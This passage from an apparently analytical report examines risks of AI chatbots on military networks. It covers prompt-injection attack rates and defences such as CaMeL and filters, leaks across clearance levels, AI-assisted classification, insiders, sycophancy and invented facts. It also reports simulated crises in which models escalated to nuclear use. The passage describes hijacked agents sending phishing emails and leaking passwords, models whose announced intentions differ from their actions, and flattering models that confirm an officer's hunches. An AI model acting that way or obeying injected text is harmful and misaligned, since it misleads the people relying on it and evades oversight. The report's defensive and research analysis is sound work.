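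If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model resists consistently in some situations and is weak in others. A list of the situations in which the model eventually fails is therefore more useful to a reviewer than the single-attempt rate.

Newer models do better on direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for the GPT-5.6 models. About 0.05 per cent of attacks typed into the chat succeeded against the main version, but attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 2.94 to 3.77 per cent of the time, depending on the version. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model had a higher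 success rate than human contestants on scenarios from the second Gray Swan contest, but cautions in a footnote that it isn't better than people at everything. A state with enough computing power could train a similar attacker.

There is some evidence that training has made these attacks much harder in practice. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, discussed one assistant that withstood 6,000 injection attempts. He thinks suppliers' training is working, but he still wouldn't recommend a model for any job where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through.

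The choice of supplier makes a large difference. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that, in a simulated environment, agents built on the most secure of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading US models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. The announcement gives only the ratio, which could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent or 60 per cent against 5 per cent. It also quotes the commerce secretary celebrating American dominance, so the government had an interest in the result.

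The gap may have narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a newer Chinese model against 31 publicly known attacks, and none of them hijacked it. CAISI then used an automated attacker that adapted to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than other models with published weights, but not as long as the American models with secret weights. The US models in CAISI's two comparisons came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results don't show how well Grok or Gemini would resist hijacking.

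Suppliers also publish different amounts of evidence. VentureBeat compared safety documents and found injection tests covering four kinds of use for Claude Opus 4.8, one for GPT-5.5 and none for Google's Gemini 3 models.

### Training, markers and filters

The simplest defences are meant to make the model itself more resistant. An operator can mark outside text as data or repeat the user's request after it. *Kairos* (2026) found that such defences barely reduced task completion but lowered the attack success rate by at most 10.2 percentage points.

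Training a model to ignore injected instructions can do more, at least in familiar tests. Meta's SecAlign, which was trained this way, let through 1.9 per cent of attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks, and completed about 80 per cent of the tasks while under attack. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested it on more open-ended tasks, where attack success rose to 9.0 per cent and task completion fell to 53.4 per cent. An analyst's work is also open-ended, so the AgentDyn figures are probably the better guide.

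Filters look for hostile text before the model acts on it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested two filters, PromptArmor and DeBERTa, on newly generated attacks. Each reduced the attacks' success rate from 17.5 per cent to 7.5 per cent. The agent completed 90 per cent of its tasks with PromptArmor, but only 40 per cent with DeBERTa. The reported rates are all multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests only about 40 cases, so small differences between defences mean little.

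Intelligence documents would be hard to filter for hostile instructions. A captured military order consists largely of commands, so a filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would also remove the intelligence.

Filters also do worse when an attack contains a false claim instead of an order. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack as any attempt by a source to influence a decision it has no authority over, whether or not it gives instructions. In one of the paper's 90 cases, an agent must settle a dispute over damaged goods, and the platform's records allow a refund of $899.99. The buyer can try to get $1,074.99 by demanding it, inventing a refund policy or falsely stating that this is the authorized amount.

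A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's goal, such as a plain demand, to 2.4 per cent, but false claims about the current situation still succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time. Restricting the tools an agent may use hardly helped. Attacks succeeded 15.4 per cent of the time, compared with 17.0 per cent with no defence, because the agent used the right tool with the wrong amount.

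Zhang and colleagues made their cases clear-cut by having the user name the record that settles the matter. Intelligence analysts rarely have such a record. Nobody can look up where the 14th Brigade really is, and the captured report might be the best evidence available, so the lie would be even harder for software to detect.

Attackers who study a defence and revise their text have defeated most published filters. Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which such attackers got past defences that had been reported to stop every attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that these attackers succeed over 90 per cent of the time against defences that rely on the model. It also describes a small preliminary test in which a control outside the model stopped all but 2.6 per cent of attacks.

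In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such code works by comparing a response with the secrets it must not contain, so it can't detect when a hostile instruction has made the model leave a troop movement out of a summary, because it has no record of the movement.

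### CaMeL and tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025, assumes that outside text will fool a model and limits the consequences. Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to find the latest reports on the 14th Brigade and send a summary to the watch officer. CaMeL would divide the work as follows:

1. A privileged model sees only the analyst's request and writes a short program: search, read, summarize, send.
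2. A quarantined model reads the reports and returns what the program asks for. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every piece of data with its origin.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a policy. It might refuse, for example, to send anything to an address that came from a captured file.

If the planted report contained an instruction to send the summary to someone else, the attack would fail because the instruction would never reach the privileged model, and the quarantined model can't send anything.

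CaMeL's protection is well established, but papers disagree about how many tasks an agent can still complete with it. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL originally completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reran CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* reports a similar result, with 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeding and 27.5 per cent of tasks completed.

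Differences in models and preparation may explain part of the gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so the operator must describe every tool's output format in advance. That takes some work, but only once for each set of tools. CaMeL also fixes its program before it reads anything, which is a harder limit. If an analyst tells an assistant to follow up whatever looks odd in a report, the steps depend on what the report says.

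Switching off CaMeL's policy checks would make it more useful but remove much of its protection. In the reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the checks blocked every attack but sharply reduced the number of completed tasks. Without the checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one of the models.

FIDES also tracks where data came from, but lets the model plan as it goes. Its designers' paper, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reports that it stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4o with its checks on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a simpler planner. Kairos intercepts an agent's actions at the edge of the system. It completed almost as many open-ended tasks as an undefended agent when not under attack, but far fewer during attacks.

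| Defence and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SecAlign, open-ended tasks (*AgentDyn*) | 9.0% | 53.4% under attack |
| PromptArmor filter (*The Devil is in the Context*) | 7.5%, against 17.5% undefended | 90% |
| DeBERTa filter (same test) | 7.5% | 40% |
| CaMeL (same test) | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| CaMeL, rerun on AgentDojo (*SecureClaw*) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 without attacks |
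| FIDES, AgentDojo (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*) | None | 8% more than a simpler planner |
| Kairos, open-ended tasks (*Kairos*) | Not comparable | 51.7% without attacks (undefended 53.3%); 37.1% under attack (undefended 55.5%) |

The tests used different models and attacks, so only the three results from *The Devil is in the Context* allow a direct comparison.

CaMeL, FIDES and Kairos mainly protect against wrong actions, and in the troop example the assistant takes no wrong action. CaMeL's quarantined model would still read the planted report while writing the summary and could leave out the troop movement. The software would then send the right officer a misleading summary. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that tracking where data came from doesn't establish whether it is true.

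An operator could still use labels to have the model answer each question twice, once from all the retrieved passages and once without those an adversary may have written, and show the analyst where the answers differ. In the troop example, the second answer would probably mention the vehicles leaving their depot. Answering twice would roughly double the computing required, and analysts might start ignoring the differences if there were too many. The method would also fail if someone removed the label before the document entered the system, for instance by retyping the captured report as an American one.

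## Leaks between clearance levels and out of the network

A chatbot can leak secrets even when nobody has planted a hostile instruction. It draws on files that belong to many groups, but it writes each answer for one person, who is usually allowed to see only a small part of what the network holds.

### Who may read what

A clearance is the government's decision that it can trust a person with information up to a certain level. To read a particular file, the person must also need it for his or her work, a condition known as need-to-know. The most sensitive material sits in compartments, which are open only to named people. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, in which an analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If every analyst's AI assistant could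 draw on all of an agency's secrets, Raymond said, "compartmentalization goes out the window". The rule he describes is much older than the company he now runs, which sells software for this problem.

In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned such customs into rules that a computer can enforce. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) sets out the modern form. Every user, program and file has a label, which consists of a level and a set of categories, such as compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories. Two rules follow:

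- **No reading up.** A user or program may read a file only if its own label dominates the file's label.
- **No writing down.** A user or program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates its own.

The second rule even stops a general who is logged in at top secret from writing an unclassified memo. It exists because people run software they can't fully trust. A program that the general starts can read whatever he can, and malicious code inside it could try to copy secrets into a file that a spy can open, but the second rule would block the copy.

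Suppose Alice and Bob both hold top-secret clearances. Alice belongs to a compartment called GULF and Bob to one called PACIFIC. The network holds three documents.

| Document | Label | Alice may read it | Bob may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule of US port visits | Secret | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's report from an Iraqi port | Top secret, GULF | Yes | No |
| Agent's report from a Chinese shipyard | Top secret, PACIFIC | No | Yes |

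The operator puts all three into one search index and gives the chatbot an account that can open them all. Alice asks which navies are having trouble with new ship engines. The shipyard report is the closest match, so the software pastes it into the model's input, and the model summarizes it for her. Alice has in effect read up. The chatbot has also written down, because it read a PACIFIC document and then wrote to a screen outside that compartment.

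The operator has to run each search with the asker's label, so that Alice's search never reads the shipyard report. If the rules were instead applied strictly to the chatbot's own account, it could not answer Alice or Bob. The account would need a label with both compartments to read everything, and it could then write only to people who belong to both, but neither Alice nor Bob does.

### Search that ignores permissions

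Search software ranks passages by how well they match a question, and a good match may come from a file the asker isn't allowed to see. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested an index shared by several organizations. Without permission checks, 98 to 100 per cent of their test queries returned another organization's data. They then labelled every passage with its owner as it entered the index and had the software return only relevant passages the asker was permitted to see. This stopped the leaks and barely slowed the search. Arceo and Narsing work for the software company Red Hat and were testing their own design. However, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, also eliminated such leaks in a test on 50,000 documents by keeping the permissions and the search index in one database.

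The software should apply the permissions during the search. If it picks the ten best passages and then deletes the forbidden ones, Alice may be left with one passage or none, even though permitted ones ranked just below the top ten. Arceo and Narsing warn that this gets worse as the collection grows. An intelligence analyst could wrongly conclude that the missing reports don't exist.

A simpler approach, giving the model everything and telling it who may know what, works badly. *PrivacyBench* (2025) tested assistants that could search a user's documents, some of which contained secrets. The search step brought up a document with a secret 62.8 per cent of the time, and assistants without special privacy instructions disclosed secrets in 15.8 per cent of the conversations that probed for them. The rate was 26.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash under direct questioning, while GPT-5 Nano averaged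 6.3 per cent.

Giving a model written access rules doesn't reliably make it follow them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) asked models to write database queries for users with different roles, and included each role's permissions in the prompt. In its benchmark of 21,502 cases, many models, especially those with published weights, often wrote queries that the rules forbade. Sometimes a model applied the rules correctly in its reasoning but still wrote a forbidden query. A database can still reject such a query, but there is no similar safeguard once a secret passage is in a chatbot's input, which is why *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends checking permissions again just before any text reaches the model.

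The index needs protection too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an attacker can recover approximate text from the numbers that the index stores for each passage, even if the original file is locked. Deleting the file may not remove this risk. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, describes research in which the numbers for deleted documents stayed in the index, open to this attack, until the operator rebuilt it. If someone loads a top-secret file onto SIPRNet by mistake, the clean-up therefore has to include the chatbot's index.

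### Secrets stored in the weights

Permission checks control what enters a model's input, but not what the model learned in training. So far the military's chatbots have mostly looked up classified information rather than been trained on it, but that may change. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays an MIT Technology Review report that the Pentagon was discussing whether companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon planned to try training on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

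Language models can repeat their training data. In 2020 a team led by Nicholas Carlini got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names and phone numbers word for word. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) studied such leaks in longer conversations, where the attacker uses early questions to prepare for later ones. It also tested whether retrieval, which lets a model search documents, makes it leak more training data. In one attack, which also steered the search, models with retrieval disclosed 34 to 65 per cent as much as the same models without it. This suggests that adding retrieval to a model trained on secrets doesn't make it leak more of them, though some leaks still occur.

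Several teams have tried to train models to withhold information from some users and not others. For example, *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) fine-tuned a model to answer according to the user's role. But *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separating the knowledge behind one permission from a model's general abilities is nearly impossible without damaging the model. Jailbreaks can also defeat training that teaches a model to respect roles.

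Treating the weights as a document that contains everything in the training data would be safer. A model trained on both GULF and PACIFIC reports should then serve only people who belong to both compartments. Training a separate model for each compartment would avoid this restriction, but Arceo and Narsing consider that too costly on a large scale. A cheaper option is to keep one shared model and train a small set of added weights for each compartment, which the software loads only for that compartment's members.

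### Conversations that outlive a permission

Chatbots often keep earlier messages so that users can continue where they left off. Suppose Bob leaves the PACIFIC compartment on a Friday. On Monday he reopens last week's conversation, which still contains passages from the shipyard report, and asks a new question about the report. If the software checks permissions only when it searches, it won't detect that he has lost the right to read those passages. The same can happen when Bob shares a conversation with a colleague, or when the software saves an answer and reuses it for the next person who asks. In a cruder failure, xAI's website let Google list saved chats.

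*SPA* (2026) describes controls for assistants that keep information from one request to the next. The assistant's memory carries a label that combines the labels of everything it has seen, and software checks the label before every action. The label can only become more restrictive, so after a week of varied work, an assistant might be unable to send anything to anyone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that this can happen quickly, and describes keeping sensitive text in sealed variables that the main model can pass on but not read, as CaMeL does. According to German, many secure systems avoid the problem by erasing questions and answers at the end of each session.

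### Answers with the wrong marking

Classified reports usually carry a marking on every paragraph as well as on the whole document, so a reader who copies one paragraph knows how to protect it. A model blends its sources, and nobody can trace which source the words in an answer came from. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that for now the only safe assumption is that an answer carries every label on the text that went in. *APPA* (2026) similarly lets an answer go only to people who may read all its sources.

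Marking each answer at the level of the most highly classified passage retrieved protects secrets but marks some answers too high. If nine of ten retrieved passages are unclassified and the tenth is top secret, the whole answer becomes top secret, even if the model made no use of the tenth. A unit with only secret terminals won't receive it. Users who find that routine answers are always top secret will be tempted to retype them without the marking. If the model chooses the marking instead, it will mark some answers too low.

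Commercial office assistants already have trouble with markings. Microsoft warns in its documentation that Copilot's summary of a team's chat messages won't show the team's "Confidential" label. Copilot also had a bug, first detected on 21 January 2026, that made it summarize confidential emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that customers had set rules to prevent this. According to a blog post, *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (Intelligibberish, 2026), Microsoft said nobody saw information they weren't already authorized to see.

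If so, the bug did not let one user read another's mail. But it showed that an assistant can ignore a label for weeks while the ordinary permissions work properly. On a classified network, even if a report's owner marked it off limits to AI tools, a similar bug could put its contents into a summary that an authorized reader then forwards.

### Crossing to a lower network

Allies and front-line units may lack access to the network where an analyst works, so a summary the model writes on JWICS may have to pass through a cross-domain solution to SIPRNet or a less classified network. Moving text to a lower classification level is called "writing down", and the rules allow it only if a trusted person or device first determines that the text is safe to release.

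*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proves a guarantee for AI agents that handle private data. Under this guarantee, nothing derived from a protected record can reach an outsider unless the release check wrongly labels it safe. A language model makes that check harder because, when it paraphrases a report, it may leave out the classification markings, code names and copied sentences that a filter can look for.

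Liu and colleagues tested a filter of this type that blocked any answer repeating eight consecutive words from a protected text. Long verbatim copying fell to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts. The test used a small model, Qwen3-8B, but the weakness is in the filter, which compares wording rather than meaning. A human reviewer would catch more than the filter when checking a few summaries a day, though probably not when checking hundreds. An operator could give the reviewer less to catch by having the model write the releasable version only from passages that are already releasable.

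### Secret conclusions from harmless records

Labels can also fail when every source is labeled correctly. One example is the hypothetical logistics model that Garrett Lee of Broadcom described. If someone asks it which units will probably face readiness problems in the next 60 days, the answer amounts to a list of military weaknesses. "No single document contained that assessment," Lee told a conference on 6 November 2026, according to MeriTalk. His company sells security software, but his reasoning holds. If all the sources were unclassified, combining their labels would label the answer unclassified too.

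Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that needs protection and that the items don't reveal on their own. The rule works for compilations that officials can foresee, such as a complete list of bases with their fuel stocks, but a chatbot makes a new compilation for each question. Just 1,000 records can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many for anyone to review beforehand.

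Ordinary access controls don't catch such inferences. Fei and Yang give the example of a user who isn't allowed to see salaries but can calculate them from hourly wages and hours worked, which the user is allowed to see. They left this kind of leak out of their benchmark because it needs a different type of rule. One option is to compare the finished answer with the guides that list what each programme must keep secret. That check would probably also need a language model, and it would make mistakes. Another option is to store certain sets of records separately, which would make the chatbot less useful.

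The risk may be greatest on unclassified networks. GenAI.mil has far more users than any classified system is likely to have, and its network connects to the internet. A logistics officer using it could produce an assessment that belongs on SIPRNet without opening a secret file, and no warning would appear on the screen.

### Using AI to classify documents

All these controls rely on correct labels, and the Pentagon now wants AI to help assign them. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot in October 2026 that will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of tools the Air Force developed. ExecutiveGov reports that the Air Force secretary will run the pilot and the under secretary for intelligence and security will oversee it. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) presented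 the system as a way to manage a growing volume of classified material.

There is a good case for trying AI to manage sensitive information. According to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), an Air Force notice said that hundreds of officials have the authority to classify information for the first time, and that they use outdated programs with high error rates. The department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Officials often classify too much, which keeps information from allies and units that need it. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that the memo was right about overclassification and that most of the information probably isn't very sensitive.

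Wallin also warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary might get wrongly released material through an ally with weaker security. Faster declassification would also give adversaries more individually harmless pieces of information to combine. On 140 million pages, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 14,000 wrong decisions. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would require checking about 30,000 randomly chosen pages and finding no errors, by the calculation used earlier for clean tests.

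The pattern of marking errors may matter more than their number. Hundreds of human officials make different mistakes, so if one marks a sensitive subject too low, another will probably mark it correctly. A single AI system may make the same mistake every time a subject comes up. If it always marked reports on a certain type of radar as unclassified, an adversary who noticed two or three of them could look for the rest. The wrong marking would also follow each report into every search index, and permission checks would show the report to everyone even if they worked perfectly.

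It isn't clear how much authority ACME will have. Feinberg's memo says that a successful system would become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. That could mean a database of officials' decisions or a system that makes decisions for them. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models the pilot would use. Reviewers should count pages marked too low separately from pages marked too high, since a system could reduce its overall error rate by correcting thousands of pages that were harmlessly marked too high while releasing a few real secrets.

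### A spy with a valid login

A spy inside the military may not need to break any of these controls. Tests of permission-aware search measure whether it blocks unauthorized users, so even a system with a perfect score provides no protection against someone who is authorized. Such a spy could always look up what his clearance allowed, but he had to know which files to look for and then read them. A chatbot can gather everything he is cleared to see on a subject, rank it by importance and list what the United States still doesn't know. The result may fit on a single page that he can memorize. Chelsea Manning had to copy files onto removable media, which guards can search for.

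A chatbot may also make existing security monitoring less effective. Security staff often look for people who open or download unusually many files. If the chatbot opens 200 reports through its own account and gives a spy a summary, a system that monitors only users' accounts may record almost nothing. The operator should therefore log, under each user's name, every passage the chatbot retrieves for them.

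Query logs record what a user wanted to know, in his own words. A list of opened files might show that Bob read the shipyard report, which is part of his job. A query log could also show that he asked which employees had access to the documents the agent stole. The answer would help someone trying to identify the agent. But logs only help if someone reads them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow until his arrest in 2001, searched the bureau's case database for his own name and address to find out whether he was a suspect. The database recorded his searches, but nobody checked them.

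Software could do some of the checking, though it would raise many false alarms. Suppose a network has 100,000 users, ten of whom are spies, and a program flags nine of the ten along with 1 per cent of the honest users. Investigators would have to look into about 1,009 people, and fewer than one in a hundred would be a spy. They could narrow the list by comparing each person's questions with their current assignment, but a careful spy will ask mostly about his own work.

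Deleting each session's log when the session ends keeps secrets from piling up, but it destroys evidence against a spy. Keeping the logs puts secrets from every compartment in one place, where the staff who run the system may be able to read them. Arceo and Narsing explicitly exclude such insiders from the threats their design covers. An operator could encrypt each compartment's logs separately and require two people to open them. It could also keep agents' true names out of the chatbot's index, since very few analysts need them.

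## Wrong and flattering answers in military decisions

An adversary who can predict a model's ordinary mistakes may be able to mislead it without a spy, a stolen login or a hidden instruction. Armies have long deceived enemy analysts with dummy tanks, false radio traffic and troop movements staged for satellites. Such deception is easier to rehearse against a chatbot than against an American analyst, because the adversary can question the public version as often as he likes. He can learn what it misreads, invents or agrees with, and then arrange real events to exploit those weaknesses.

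### Invented facts

A language model picks probable words, so it is usually right about well-documented subjects but may give a believable wrong answer about obscure ones, such as the range of a little-known missile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods instead of obvious failures, so readers have little warning that an answer is wrong.

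Retrieval helps if the database contains the answer. If it doesn't, the model may make one up, just as a model made up terms when writing test questions for EdgeRunner AI.

No known public figures show how often the military's chatbots invent facts. But even if only 1 per cent of a model's claims were invented, independently of one another, a one-page brief with 20 claims would have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one invention (1 − 0.99^20).

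An adversary can find these errors about his own forces more easily than American testers can, because he knows the right answers. Suppose a navy asks several public chatbots for the range of its new anti-ship missile. They all give 300 kilometres, the range of an older missile with a similar name, but the true figure is 500. The navy could keep its ships 400 kilometres from an American task force and hope that a staff officer's chatbot describes the task force as out of range. A chatbot's supplier is also unlikely to flag a question about a missile's range.

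The plan would fail if the classified database held a report with the true range and the software retrieved it. Invented claims are therefore most useful to an adversary when American intelligence has collected little on the subject.

### Hunches returned as analysis

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A model can learn from this to support whatever view a question implies. The General Services Administration called Grok sycophantic, but there is no known public sycophancy score for any military copy.

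Suppose a country wants the United States to expect a landing in the north of an island while it prepares one in the south. It moves landing craft into northern ports in daylight. An American officer notices and asks a chatbot whether recent reports point to a northern landing. A sycophantic model lists the reports that support the officer's hunch first and plays down the ones from the south. The officer pastes the answer into a brief, and the commander reads it as analysis, unaware that the model took its conclusion from the officer's question. If three officers have the same hunch, the commander gets three briefs that seem to confirm one another.

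The damage from a flattering model depends on how often it confirms an officer's wrong hunches. If a hunch has an even chance of being right, and the model confirms a share *a* of correct hunches and a share *b* of wrong ones, the chance that the hunch is right after the model confirms it is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A model that confirms 90 per cent of correct hunches and 10 per cent of wrong ones raises the chance to 90 per cent. A model that still confirms 90 per cent of correct hunches but also 80 per cent of wrong ones raises it only to 53 per cent. An officer who mistakes the second model for the first will be 90 per cent sure of a hunch that has a 53 per cent chance of being right.

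Testers can estimate both numbers by taking questions with known answers and asking the model each one twice, with the user suggesting a different answer each time. Officers can also protect themselves by asking what the reports show before they mention what they suspect.

### Answers that change with the wording

A model may give different answers to two questions that a person would treat as the same. For example, one analyst might ask whether a brigade's exercise near a border is routine, while another, using the same reports, asks whether the brigade's build-up there is preparation for an attack. The words "exercise" and "build-up" appear in different kinds of text, so each makes a different answer more probable.

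An adversary can influence which word analysts use. If its government announces an exercise, and its newspapers and its officers on the radio also call it an exercise, American analysts will probably repeat the word in their reports and in their questions to the chatbot.

He can also set deadlines. If he issues an ultimatum that expires on Friday, staff will mention it in nearly every question they ask the model that week. Simulated crises provide some evidence that a deadline can greatly change what a model recommends.

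### Models in simulated crises

Two studies from 2024 prompted much of the concern about using language models as military advisers. As Payne (2026) recounts in *AI Arms and Influence*, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

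Kenneth Payne of King's College London thought such studies were too short or simple to show how reputation and learning affect a crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and showed the change only to the side that had made the move.

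At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Their most conciliatory move, returning to the starting line, made up 6.9 per cent of actions.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
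| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both through simulated accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

The wins leave out games between copies of the same model.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when a deadline was added. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won most of its games. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called it the safest of the three models. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave it a restraint that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome, though he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

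The games also show how an opponent can exploit a model's forecasts. In two deadline games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's threats often went further than its actions, and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 then launched one. In one of those games, Gemini had written that the empty threats might be cover for a real attack. People make this mistake too. Egypt held repeated exercises along the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence took the final build-up for another one. But with a model, an adversary can test the public version beforehand to learn roughly how many false alarms it takes before the model stops predicting an attack.

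The 95 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a chatbot would recommend nuclear weapons to a real commander. Payne's scoring gave territory to whichever side acted more aggressively, in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game. Both sides also lost forces in heavy fighting, but the rules still gave a model good reason to escalate. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

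Payne replies that the models had the same instructions and behaved very differently, so the instructions can't fully explain their behaviour. That is a fair defence of his findings about differences between models, but not of those about the overall level of violence. The effect of the deadlines is also uncertain, because they came with particular scenarios and Payne could not fully separate the two. He also cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. The study did not include Grok, and OpenAI has since released newer models than GPT-5.2.

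Games like these are most useful for identifying behaviour that a reviewer should look for in the military copy. Payne's main advice to testers is to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. A reviewer could easily do this by asking the model for advice on the same crisis with and without a deadline and comparing the answers.

### Officers who accept a machine's advice

The usual safeguard against a model's errors is a person who reviews its output. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, weakens that safeguard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examined accidents with Tesla cars, airliners and military air defences, and warned that this bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors. People may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an officer may fail to respond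 to a troop movement because the model's brief left it out.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured automation bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

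Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Over-reliance was highest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew more. This is worrying for the Pentagon, which opened its chatbots to a very large workforce in less than a year. Many of those users probably know only a little about AI and trust the tools too much.

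In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. The cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check each aircraft against a guide, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias. They suggest that military education may be the reason but say they can't prove it.

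A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets resisted the AI because they could see the answer for themselves. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. If this explanation is right, the cadets might not resist the AI on a task they found hard. Michael Horowitz also told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

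The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-placed trust. In real life it often would be, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers may likewise assume a chatbot is accurate because it was approved for a classified network, even if the approval tests dealt mostly with security.

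Human review will probably work less well on a chatbot's briefs than it did in these experiments. Participants looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they received any advice. An officer usually reads the chatbot's summary first and may never open the reports behind it. Commanders could come closer to the experiments' conditions by having a second analyst reach a conclusion from the original reports before seeing the chatbot's.

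A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An adversary who knows of a rare mistake in a reliable model may therefore have a better chance of getting it past a reviewer than with a poor model.

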